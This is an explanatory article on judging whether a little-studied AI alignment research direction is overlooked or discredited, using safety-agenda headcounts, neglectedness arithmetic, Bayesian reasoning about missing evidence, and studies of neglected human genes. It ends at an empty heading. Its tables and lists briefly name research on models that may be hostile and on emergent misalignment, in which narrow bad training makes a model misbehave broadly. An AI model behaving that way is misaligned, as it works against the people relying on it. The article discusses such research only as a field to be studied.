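# How to tell whether a quiet AI alignment research direction is overlooked or discredited

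## What low activity in a research direction can mean

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that become more capable than the people supervising them. Some researchers train language models on human judgements of their answers. Others examine a model's internal workings to find out how it arrives at an answer, or have two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, a method called debate. A research direction is a problem together with a family of methods for solving it. Hundreds of people work on some directions, and fewer than five work on others.

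A research direction with few papers may be overlooked or discredited, and it is hard to tell which from outside because the list of papers is short in both cases. A direction is overlooked if few people work on it for reasons unrelated to whether the idea would work, and discredited if researchers avoid it because they have evidence or arguments that it would not.

### How people count activity

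Activity is the visible work on a direction, which you can count in papers, posts, people or money. The most detailed recent count for alignment is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series, which covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links to papers, forum posts and other pages, kept about 800, and sorted them into about 70 "research agendas", which roughly correspond to directions. For most agendas, they name researchers and funders, list some of the year's outputs, and estimate staff in full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one).

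| Agenda | What it involves | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | testing what models can do | 100 or more | 34 |
| Sparse coding | splitting a model's internal activity into readable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | proving that outputs meet a formal specification | 10–100 | 5 |
| Control | getting safe work out of models that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
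| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | modelling how AI agents interact | 10 | 12 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 6 |

Research agendas rank differently by output than by staff. Guaranteed-safe AI has fewer outputs than the learning-theoretic agenda but at least three times as many staff. Several of the staff estimates span a factor of ten, so a modest difference between two agendas means little. Funding is the weakest measure because Arb Research names funders but does not collate public funding figures, and gives sums for only a few entries, such as more than $1 million for one of the newer agendas.

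The reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and they warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against either. AE Studio, a company with a programme for finding overlooked alignment ideas, complained that the three papers initially listed under its name had titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), omitted an active agenda called "Social-instinct AGI" until its researcher pointed this out in the comments.

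Headcounts of the whole field are no more reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time staff in 67 active organisations. Arb Research puts more than 500 on "iterative alignment" alone, the routine work of training models towards better answers. The two figures are compatible only because Arb Research includes the teams at most AI companies that refine models after their initial training, whereas the field count includes 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that the field count measures employment at organisations that call their work "AI safety", and so misses Chinese groups and academics who do the same work without using the term. The count also gave the commenter's own centre 10 staff, where the commenter would have said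 18.

### Where a direction begins and ends

Counting the work in a research direction requires deciding what belongs to it, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Arb Research groups work into agendas based on similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". In 2025 its reviewers split and merged many of the previous year's agendas and changed the top-level division of the field, so a direction can shrink or disappear between editions while its researchers continue the same work. For example, the 2025 edition lists Steve Byrnes, previously listed under "Social-instinct AGI", under "Brainlike-AGI Safety". The headings also overlap, and one Google DeepMind paper on discouraging models from multi-step cheating appears in three places. Game-theoretic alignment, which treats humans and AI systems as players in a game, has no heading, and its papers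 are spread across control, corrigibility, assistance games and multi-agent theory.

Other maps divide the field differently. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides it partly by stage of work, starting with risk assessment and moving on to the specification, design and verification of a system. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the same 2025 data by the problem each agenda might help to solve. It lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. The learning-theoretic agenda, with its three people, is one of the 24, so it is nearly empty when counted as a separate direction but belongs to a crowded area when agendas are grouped by problem.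 Linda Linsefors's *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) states the general point in its title.

Any research direction can be defined so narrowly that nobody is working on it, so someone with a favourite idea can make it look overlooked. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health.

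People who disagree about whether a topic is empty often disagree about what counts as part of it. The forum post *PSA* said that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and listed one research centre, probably a second, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred people", but included work on supervising, testing and understanding present models, most of which *PSA* treated as indirect. Gavin had wanted the first of the annual reviews, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, to cover alignment alone, but widened the scope to safety when people pointed out that the strict boundary would exclude most of the work.

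### Seven explanations

Suppose the boundary is settled and the count is still low. At least seven different histories could lie behind it.

1. Nobody has tried. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly, was a new agenda in 2025 and had 17 listed outputs by the end of the review year; the likeliest reason for the earlier quiet is that nobody had run the experiment.
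2. People tried, failed and published. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and said that it would give them lower priority.
3. People tried, failed and did not publish. A company team spends three months on a training method, sees no improvement and moves on (an invented case, because the real ones leave nothing to cite).
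4. People judged it hopeless without a test. One commenter on *PSA* attributes a slump in theoretical alignment to the difficulty of seeing how it fits today's language models, which is an opinion about fit and not a failed experiment.
5. An obstacle such as cost or missing tools blocks it. Another commenter there observes that a direct experiment on aligning superintelligent AI requires a superintelligent AI, the very thing it would be dangerous to build.
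6. The work goes on under another name. Arb Research notes that some academics write of "steerability" where others write of alignment, so a search for the usual word can miss them.
7. The work is secret. Arb Research lists Conjecture, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs as active but without public technical safety output that year, and outsiders cannot tell how much of their work is confidential and how much merely unfinished.

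The explanations in this list don't divide neatly into "overlooked" and "discredited". An untried idea and a blocked one both count as overlooked, but the untried idea needs someone to try it, while the next person to work on the blocked one will also get stuck unless the obstacle has gone. Work done under another name or in private is neither overlooked nor discredited, because people are actively pursuing it and it just isn't being counted. An idea that was dismissed without a test could be either, depending on whether there was a good argument for dismissing it. A failed attempt is evidence against the version that people tried, with the models and tools they had, which may not be the version a newcomer has in mind.

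Several explanations can also hold at once. Theoretical alignment faces doubts about its relevance and lacks a system to test it on, but the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, continues to pursue it. A commenter defending that programme says its methods apply directly to language models. Published negative results also don't reliably make researchers leave a direction. Sparse coding still had more listed outputs than any other agenda in the table above, despite the negative results of 2025.

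### Why neglect can count in an idea's favour

One influential way of choosing problems treats low activity as good news. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and it scores a problem on importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a quantitative version for 80,000 Hours in late 2014. The quantitative version defines each factor as a ratio:

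- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what someone choosing where to work wants to know.

If one direction has 3 researchers and another has 75, one more person enlarges the first by 33% and the second by 1.3%, so the first scores 25 times higher on neglectedness. If the two are equally important, and a given percentage increase in staff buys the same progress in each, the newcomer does 25 times as much good in the smaller one. The second condition holds when progress grows with the logarithm of resources. If R people solve a share k · ln R of the problem, one more person adds about k/R, a gain inversely proportional to the number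 already there. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish this way, because people take the best opportunities first. It also favours neglected problems because one that nobody has worked on could easily prove more solvable than people think, and trying it gives information about how solvable it is.

80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only where others neglect the problem "for bad reasons". Its counterexample is ageing, which few institutes work on directly, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. If that belief is correct, the formula accounts for it under tractability. A direction's advantage therefore depends on which of the seven explanations applies. If the direction with three researchers has never been tried before, its 25-fold advantage stands. If several competent teams tried it and gave up, it is less tractable than it looks, and a 25-fold reduction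 in tractability would cancel the advantage. If 27 more people are doing the same work under another name, the direction is less neglected than it looks, with 30 researchers and an advantage of only 2.5. To avoid missing such hidden work, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, however obscure, unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise.

Few people do the arithmetic that the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework calls for, as *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* concedes. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, also doubts that the strict definitions describe how people typically apply the three factors, and *Against neglectedness* contends that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Applying the factors informally is riskier than doing the arithmetic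 when judging research directions, because people can count a low headcount in a direction's favour without asking why it is low.

### When a cause is too neglected

The formula also has a problem when almost nobody works on an idea, even if everyone agrees that the idea is sound. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) looked at animal welfare issues on which seemingly nobody worked, including baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. Šimčikas initially saw this neglect as an advantage, then noticed the disadvantages of being first. The first people to work on a problem have to build up the knowledge from nothing. Their organisation will consist of beginners with no one to train them, and they must win over supporters who have never heard of the problem, whereas an established cause already has teachers, working organisations and donors who understand it.

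If a direction takes a lot to get started, returns rise before they fall, and the first person to work on it may achieve less than the tenth. The logarithmic rule is then misleading for the most neglected directions, which it scores highest. It can't score a direction that nobody works on, because adding one person to none is an infinite percentage increase, as Šimčikas acknowledged in the comments. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales but is unsure, because early work produces valuable information. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that describes how existing work changes the value of additional work and so can allow for rising returns.

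Šimčikas called the objection a minor one that can be outweighed by the value of learning whether a new cause is promising. Its weight depends on how much expertise carries over from neighbouring fields and on the size of the commitment, both of which came up in the replies. A research direction that can borrow existing models, code and benchmarks takes less work to start than one that needs its own. One person spending a few months in an empty direction may use all of that time on preparation, whereas a larger effort could get through the preparation and reach the more productive work that follows. Several small efforts in different empty directions could each stop before that point and leave disappointing results that provide little evidence about the ideas.

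## What silence alone can show

Suppose you have settled where a research direction begins and ends, searched for work on it under every name you can think of, and found nothing. An empty search is an observation, and it supports an explanation to the extent that the explanation made it likely. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for updating beliefs, gives the size of the effect. Your probability for an explanation after the search equals your probability before it, multiplied by how likely the explanation made the result, and divided by how likely the result was overall. In symbols, with H for the explanation and O for the observation:

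P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

P(H) is the prior probability and P(H | O) the posterior. P(O) is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when you compare two of them. The comparison then depends only on the priors and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an empty search is under one explanation than under the other. If the ratio is close to 1, the empty search barely changes their relative odds.

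### When an empty search counts as evidence

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, used Bayes' rule to show that in many ordinary cases absence of evidence is evidence of absence, contrary to the motto scientists like to repeat. If tracks in the snow are more likely when a bear has visited your cabin than when none has, then looking for tracks and finding none makes a visit less likely. You have to look, because someone who stays indoors sees no tracks either way. You also have to use whatever else you know about how tracks appear and disappear. If a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying with you, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way.

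Finding no papers on a research direction is evidence against a long history of failed attempts. Researchers leave some failures unpublished, but each failed attempt had some chance of producing a paper, so the more attempts there were, the less likely a search is to find none. How strong this evidence is depends on how often failures get published, and Stephens's argument shows only which way the evidence points, not how strongly.

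### How likely failures are to leave no trace

Suppose each failed attempt has probability q of leaving a record that your search would find, independently of the others. If k attempts failed, the probability that your search finds no record of any of them is (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.2, this probability is 51% for three failures and 11% for ten, and it first drops below 5% at 14.

The value of q can easily be as low as 0.2, because a failure has to pass several steps before an outsider hears of it. Historians have the same difficulty when a chronicler doesn't mention an event. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's method, which multiplies the chance that the chronicler noticed the event, the chance that they recorded it, and the chance that the record survived. If each is 0.9, the chronicler's silence raises the probability that the event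 never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, that probability rises to just under 0.6. For a failed experiment, the team has to conclude that the method failed (and not merely lose interest), write up the result, and put it somewhere a searcher will look. If each of these steps succeeds a little under 60% of the time, q is about 0.2.

Ecologists use the same formula to decide how often to visit a site before declaring a species absent. Murn and Holloway (2016), in *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation in detection*, analysed 359 visits to 17 territories in South Africa's Kruger National Park where white-headed vultures were known to be nesting. The chance of seeing a vulture on any one visit was 0.207, so an observer needs 13 empty visits for 95% confidence that a territory has none. In *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes*, a more intensive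 survey method raised the chance of detection from 0.19 to 0.33 and cut the required visits from 15 to 7. Asking researchers directly, or reading workshop papers and forum comments as well as journals, raises q in the same way.

Murn and Holloway could measure their detection rate because they started with known nests. To do the same for research, you would need a list of failed attempts compiled whether or not anyone published them, as researchers in a few other sciences have done. Murn and Holloway also warn against confusing the probability of seeing nothing when the birds are there with the probability that the birds are there when you have seen nothing. If vultures occupied 90% of all territories, the chance that a pair was nesting in the one you were watching would still be about 31% after 13 empty visits.

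The formula also assumes that attempts go unpublished independently, which is doubtful in a field where a few organisations do much of the work. Suppose that half of all directions are tried only inside organisations that never publish failures, and the other half only inside organisations that publish 40% of them. The average q is still 0.2, but three failures now all go unpublished 61% of the time. Ten failures all go unpublished 50% of the time, compared with 11% under independence, so a direction could fail many times and still look untried.

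Competition can lead rivals to keep quiet about their failures. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled two firms choosing between two lines of research. Each firm benefits when its rival works in the wrong direction, so neither reveals its dead ends. The firms waste effort repeating each other's failures, and they also abandon the riskier line too early. Silence could therefore follow either a real dead end or a premature retreat from an idea that would have worked. How far the model applies to alignment is uncertain, since a company gains less from a rival's failed safety research than from a rival's failed product. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) points out that nobody can see that an attempt repeats an earlier one if the earlier one left no record.

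### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Take a direction on which you have found no papers, and suppose that only three histories are possible:

- Nobody has seriously considered the idea, for reasons unrelated to its merit. You give this a prior of 0.5. Nothing has put people off, so somebody might well have published a proposal or a small experiment by now, and you put the chance of finding no papers at 0.6.
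- Three teams tried it and failed. The prior is 0.3, and with q = 0.2 the chance of finding no papers is 0.51.
- People dismissed it without a test. The prior is 0.2. Those who think an idea hopeless seldom write about it, so the chance of finding no papers is 0.8.

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.30, 0.153 and 0.16, which add up to 0.613. Dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors.

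| History | Prior | Chance of no papers | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.49 |
| Tried three times, failed | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| Dismissed untested | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.26 |

A careful search that turned up nothing has lowered the probability that the idea is overlooked only from 0.50 to 0.49. The other two histories, dismissal and failure, have swapped order, but only slightly. The largest likelihood ratio in the table, between dismissal and failure, is about 1.6, which is too small to overturn a firm opinion. Someone who started out thinking that the idea was valuable but neglected, or that it was a dead end, will still think so.

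### Which inputs would change the answer

Silence is weak evidence for choosing among the three explanations here because all of them make it fairly likely. If one of them made silence unlikely, silence would be good evidence against that explanation. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the rest of the example fixed.

| Change to the example | Overlooked | Tried and failed | Dismissed untested |
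|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Failures almost never appear (q = 0.05) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Half of failures appear (q = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Critics usually publish (chance of silence after dismissal 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| The idea is obvious and cheap to try (chance of silence if overlooked 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

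Raising q to 0.5 nearly rules out a history of failed attempts as the explanation for silence. It doesn't rule out that researchers dismissed the idea without testing it, because people who never ran an experiment have no result to withhold. Only a habit of publishing objections would rule out dismissal. In a field where both failures and objections are regularly published, silence would be good evidence that an idea is overlooked.

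The result changes most with the chance that an overlooked idea would have stayed quiet for so long, an input people rarely discuss. If an idea would occur to any competent researcher, takes a week to test and would bring its discoverer recognition, it is unlikely that everyone has missed it. An idea that requires knowledge of two distant subjects could easily go unnoticed for years. So the same empty search supports different conclusions about the two ideas, even if q is the same for both.

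The probability also depends on how many failures we assume. If we assume ten instead of three, each published or not independently of the others, the probability of a history of failure falls from 0.25 to about 0.07. A single failure would leave no trace 80% of the time, so an empty search does little to rule out one discouraging attempt.

People sometimes reason from a lack of arguments instead of a lack of papers, concluding that because nobody has made a good case for a direction, there probably isn't one. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, proved that finding no good argument for a claim lowers its probability if four conditions hold. You must be unsure how many good arguments exist, the claim must be more probable the more of them there are, you must be less likely to find none when many exist, and your failure to find one must matter only as evidence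 of how many exist.

Eva and Hartmann consider the most pressing objection to be that the same proof works in reverse, so finding no argument against a claim raises its probability. A quiet research direction usually has neither a defence nor a refutation, and anyone who counts only one of these absences is ignoring relevant evidence. The two absences cancel out if good arguments for and against the idea would have been equally likely to surface. If defenders of ideas publish more readily than critics, the lack of a defence counts for more.

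### Asking why the traces are missing

Silence is often weak evidence in the sciences of the deep past. The coelacanth, a fish, disappears from the fossil record in the Cretaceous, and palaeontologists thought it had died out until someone caught a living one off South Africa in 1938. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer describes the usual view among philosophers, that missing traces are strong evidence of absence only where people had good reason to expect traces. Brewer accepts this but argues that scientists should sometimes act on weak evidence of absence anyway, because doing so makes them investigate why the traces are missing.

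The example is a dispute about when plate tectonics began. Certain rocks that may form only where plates collide are almost never more than about a billion years old. The geologist Robert Stern concluded that the present episode of plate movement began less than about a billion years ago. Others replied that older rocks of these types had formed and then eroded. Stern answered that erosion affects each type differently, so it should have broken up the pattern in which the types appear and disappear together, but the pattern remains. He also noted that traces survive from a still earlier period, which makes it doubtful that everything in between was destroyed. In both replies, Stern was trying to estimate the geological equivalent of q, using assumptions that other geologists can check.

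If the groups most likely to have tried an idea published their failures on related ideas in the same years, they would probably have published a failure on this one too, so their silence is stronger evidence that they did not try it and fail. Their silence is very weak evidence if they published no failures at all. This reasoning assumes that a group treats all its failures alike, but it may withhold one that is embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

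### What other people's choices reveal

The case for neglected directions set out earlier assumed that the number of people in a direction has no bearing on how good it is. A simple model from effective altruism shows what happens when it does. It keeps the logarithmic rule for returns but multiplies it by how promising the direction is. Promise has two parts, the part you can perceive, p, and a part you cannot, u, which may be positive or negative and averages zero. If a direction already has resources r, the good done by a little more work, the marginal impact, is then

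marginal impact = (p + u) / r

You cannot see u, so you have to use its expected value given what you can see, including r. If other people choose directions at random, or for reasons unrelated to what you care about, r carries no information about u. In that case, the expected value of u is zero and marginal impact is p/r. If two directions look equally promising, with p = 10, but one has 2 researchers and the other has 20, a little more work would then do 5 units of good in the first and 0.5 in the second.

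If the other researchers share your aims and know things you don't, they will tend to join directions where u is high and leave those where it is low, so a small headcount is evidence that u is low. If u is −4 for the small direction and +5 for the large one, marginal impact is 6/2 = 3 for the small direction and 15/20 = 0.75 for the large one, so the small direction's advantage shrinks from tenfold to fourfold. If u is −8 for the small direction and +10 for the large one, the marginal impacts are 2/2 = 1 and 20/20 = 1, and the advantage disappears.

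The model predicts the last pair of numbers for perfectly informed people who share your aims. These people move to directions where they would have more impact until every occupied direction offers the same marginal impact. Knowing that a direction has few people then tells you nothing about the value of joining it. A direction stays empty because even its first researcher would achieve less than one more researcher elsewhere, so complete neglect is a bad sign.

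In terms of the derivative, write n for neglectedness, 1/r. The expected marginal impact is (p + E[u | n]) × n, where E[u | n] is the expected hidden promise of a direction that neglected. As n rises, expected impact changes at the rate

p + E[u | n] + n × (dE[u | n] / dn)

When others choose at random, the last two terms are zero and the rate is p. When they are informed, the last term is negative, and the rate is below p on average.

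Comparing only directions that look equally promising and tractable to you avoids the problem only if other researchers know no more than you do. If they know more, their choices reflect information that the comparison doesn't control for. The adjustment for neglect is largest for newcomers, who have the most to learn from what experienced researchers avoid.

Researchers and funders are not perfectly informed and do not agree about everything, so real cases lie between the extremes. It therefore helps to look for ideas that people neglect for reasons other than merit. You may be able to predict part of a direction's neglect from a difference in values, for example because most funders care less than you do about people who will live in the distant future. If that difference is unrelated to u, expected impact again rises at the rate p with the part of n that the difference predicts. In the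 numerical example, the direction with two researchers regains its tenfold advantage if you know that funders ignored it for such a reason.

We can discount the silence around an idea if the reason for it is independent of the idea's merit, but that can be hard to establish. A company might ignore an alignment idea because it would not improve next year's product, which seems unrelated to whether the idea would work. But ideas that do nothing for present systems often can't be tested on them either, so the company's neglect may still be some evidence against the idea. Almost anyone attached to an idea can also come up with an unflattering reason why others have ignored it. The reason counts for more if you could have named it before you knew how many people worked on the idea.

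### How people handle information they cannot see

Both calculations require you to consider failures that nobody published and reasons that nobody gave. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested how well people account for information they aren't shown. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six drawn. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. After a guess of "above", the computer showed every remaining number above 100, adding lower ones only if needed to make up three. After a guess of "below", it did the reverse. Participants had answered questions to show that they understood this rule, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

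In one round the first number was 150, and a participant who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four visible numbers average 130. Two other numbers were missing. The computer would have shown any above 100, so each must have been 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. Counting both as 70 lowers the estimate to 110. In a control group of 38 people, who saw the same numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, the median answer was 110. Among the 74 people who had to work out the missing numbers themselves, it was 120.

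Enke scored errors on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the estimate of someone who completely ignores the missing numbers. Across eight rounds, people with missing numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher on average than the control group. But in the main experiment and two variants of it, 60% of participants were typically at one end of the scale or the other, either using the correct method or ignoring the missing numbers completely. Among the roughly half of participants who used a consistent method, 87% did one of these, and very few made a partial correction.

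Participants erred mostly because they didn't think of the missing numbers at all. Almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked directly for the average of a set of numbers that were all above or all below 100. People also ignored missing numbers that the computer had left out at random, which required no reasoning about selection. Making the arithmetic harder increased neglect, even when every missing number was certain to be a 70. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30.

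Someone who made the same mistake about a research direction would treat the papers they could see as all the attempts ever made, which sets q = 1. In the worked example, that reduces the probability of a history of failure to zero and raises the probability that the idea is overlooked from 0.49 to 0.65. Researchers may be less prone to this mistake than Enke's participants, because they know that failures often go unpublished and may think of them without a hint. But Enke's participants knew the exact rule that hid the numbers, whereas nobody knows q for alignment, and Enke expects the correction to be much harder outside the laboratory.

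*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports similar evidence from a task closer to choosing a project. Participants made investments after learning from the outcomes of others, and strong selection neglect made them too optimistic. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors reject more of the bad projects, which makes the visible outcomes better than those of a typical project. Similarly, a newcomer who judges a line of research by the published results of its most careful teams may overestimate how well an average attempt would go.

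In Enke's experiment, people who first completed six rounds, learning the true average and what they would have earned, showed no less neglect afterwards. Disagreement did not help either. Enke (2017), a working paper also titled *What You See Is All There Is*, describes an earlier version of the experiment in which participants saw the estimates of two others who had received the same information and could then revise their own. Most kept their original answer, whether it was right or wrong. The hint worked better than experience or disagreement because it directed people to the missing numbers. For a quiet research direction, the equivalent is to ask who would have tried the idea, and whether you would have heard if they had failed.

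## Workable ideas that are passed over

A field can ignore a good idea for decades even though no one has found a fault in it. The clearest evidence comes from research on human genes. The Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003, made it possible to list the roughly 20,000 human genes that carry instructions for making proteins. Yet The New York Times (2018) reported that about 5,400 of them had never been the subject of a dedicated paper, while 2,000 took up 90% of recent studies.

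### What predicts the attention a gene gets

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) tests how well a gene's physical, chemical and biological properties alone predict the number of papers about it. The study used 430 such properties of 12,948 genes, including the gene's length and how much of its protein a cell contains. A statistical model trained on 90% of the genes predicted the number of papers about each of the other genes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the model ranked the genes in exactly the right order. With only 15 of the properties, the correlation was 0.61.

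Biologists had long suspected that all 15 properties affect how easy a gene is to study by traditional methods. For example, a protein that is plentiful in many tissues is easier to detect than a rare one. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that how much a gene is studied depends mainly on the properties that made experiments easier in the 1980s and 1990s, not on its importance to the body or to disease.

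The early choices persisted after the methods improved. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 account for 49% of the literature of 2015. Within a family of closely related genes, the first to be named (such as AKT1) typically has more papers than the second (AKT2). Adding the number of papers on the matching genes in mice, flies and other laboratory organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

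Attention partly follows importance. The most-studied genes are three to five times more likely than others to be sensitive to mutations or to turn up in genetic studies of human traits, but they get 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Funding shows the same pattern. US National Institutes of Health spending on a gene had a correlation of only 0.43 with predictions based on the gene's known links to disease. The correlation was 0.70 for the model based on a gene's properties and its research history in other organisms, and adding the disease links raised it only to 0.73.

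Several of the 15 properties measure how badly a gene tolerates mutations, which Stoeger and colleagues also use as a sign of importance, so some of what their model attributes to ease of study may be due to importance. But a lack of importance can't explain the neglect of individual genes such as C1orf106, which had the second-strongest genetic link of any gene to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Nobody followed it up until a few years ago, when experiments showed that it helps control the stability of junctions between cells.

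Of the 27% of genes that had never received the equivalent of one full paper, 83% already had data that could help someone plan an experiment. For most of these genes, the original difficulty had probably gone, but researchers still avoided them. Stoeger and colleagues estimate that studying every gene adequately would take at least five more decades at the current rate.

### Where little-studied genes drop out

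Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, so they ought to draw attention to neglected ones. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson and colleagues (2024) looked for where this fails. Little-studied genes might seldom appear in the results, the scientists who ran the experiment might not pursue those that do, or later researchers might not take up those that are reported.

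The largest set of results came from 148 transcriptomic studies, which look for genes whose activity differs significantly, for instance between healthy and diseased tissue. These genes are called hits. The studies found 18,295 hits, which were about as well studied as human genes in general, so the experiments were finding neglected genes. But the studies' titles and abstracts named only 161 of the hits, and these were much better studied than the rest. Another 1,678 papers cited the 148 studies, and their titles and abstracts named 692 of the hits, again mostly well-studied genes. Neglected genes were therefore left out when researchers wrote up their results, and later researchers did little to bring them back.

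Richardson and colleagues repeated the analysis for three other kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Studies | Hit genes | Named in the original papers | Named in citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptomics | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| CRISPR screens, which disable genes to see what changes | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Protein-binding experiments | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
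| Genome-wide association studies, which link DNA variants to traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

The evidence of bias is that the genes named in abstracts were better studied than the other hits. If authors had picked hits at random, the two groups would have been about equally well studied. The difference remained when Richardson and colleagues counted only one randomly chosen gene per abstract. The low percentages alone are not evidence of bias, because an abstract has room for only a few genes and 148 abstracts could not have covered all 18,295. Being a hit in at least one transcriptomic study is also weak evidence of a gene's importance, because about nine in ten protein-coding genes were hits.

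Researchers can have a good reason to name a familiar gene, because finding it in the expected place suggests that the experiment worked. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, a commentary on the earlier study, describes the typical slide as an impenetrable network of results with a few well-known genes picked out as validation. These genes add little to what people already know, though, and the unfamiliar hits stay in the data files.

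Richardson and colleagues collected 45 factors that other researchers had proposed as influences on the choice of gene, and found that 33 correlated with selection in at least one kind of experiment. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a widely used catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made ring of DNA) for the gene, and the most informative factor measured on a scale was the number of existing papers. Neither correlation establishes a cause. Laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study, so the plasmids may be a result of attention. Many of the factors also overlap, and the researchers lacked suitable data to test others, such as the effect on a researcher's career.

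Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on well-studied ones, though researchers might avoid such genes because they expect fewer citations. Richardson and colleagues checked 602 disease-related topics separately and found a significant relationship between a gene's popularity and citations in 29. In 27 of these, papers on less popular genes received more citations. The team found no significant relationship for genome-wide association studies or gene-expression profiling, so researchers using these methods have little to gain or lose in citations by naming an obscure gene.

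The group also followed up Sfpq, a gene nobody had studied in connection with ageing, which they found using an early version of their software for identifying understudied genes. Other researchers had shown that cells need Sfpq to copy long genes into RNA, and its activity falls in ageing mice. This suggested that long genes in general become less active with age, and data from several species supported the idea. The group published the result in December 2022, and two other groups published the same finding within about three months. The idea was workable, but Richardson and colleagues were not the only people to have noticed it.

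### Why this neglect can be diagnosed

Geneticists can tell that some of these genes are overlooked because they have evidence that does not depend on the genes' popularity. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people across the whole genome, so it can identify a gene however many papers have been written about it. In the model from the previous section, a direction's hidden promise u had to be guessed from the size of the crowd, but such a study measures part of u directly. Dunham notes that the imbalance would not matter if researchers knew they were studying the right genes, but these studies keep linking neglected genes to disease. Drugs aimed at genes with such support are also more likely to succeed.

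The evidence is somewhat biased. Protein-binding experiments favour abundant proteins, and the typical hit in a genome-wide association study is already better studied than 75% of genes. Genes without a full paper also turn up less often in large experiments, so some of them may matter less. In a published reply to a reviewer, Richardson and colleagues write that the choice of genes does not reflect biological importance as measured by genome-wide data. That claim is stronger than the threefold to fivefold enrichment in the 2018 study supports. The data can justify calling C1orf106 overlooked, but they do not show that every gene without a paper is overlooked.

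Research on popular genes can also yield more than people expect. As a graduate student, Dunham worked on the C4 genes, whose role in the immune system seemed well established. Nearly 30 years later, other researchers showed that variation in the same genes contributes to schizophrenia. Independent evidence that a neglected gene is promising is a reason to study it, but it doesn't show that research on popular genes is no longer useful.

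### What a risky topic costs a researcher

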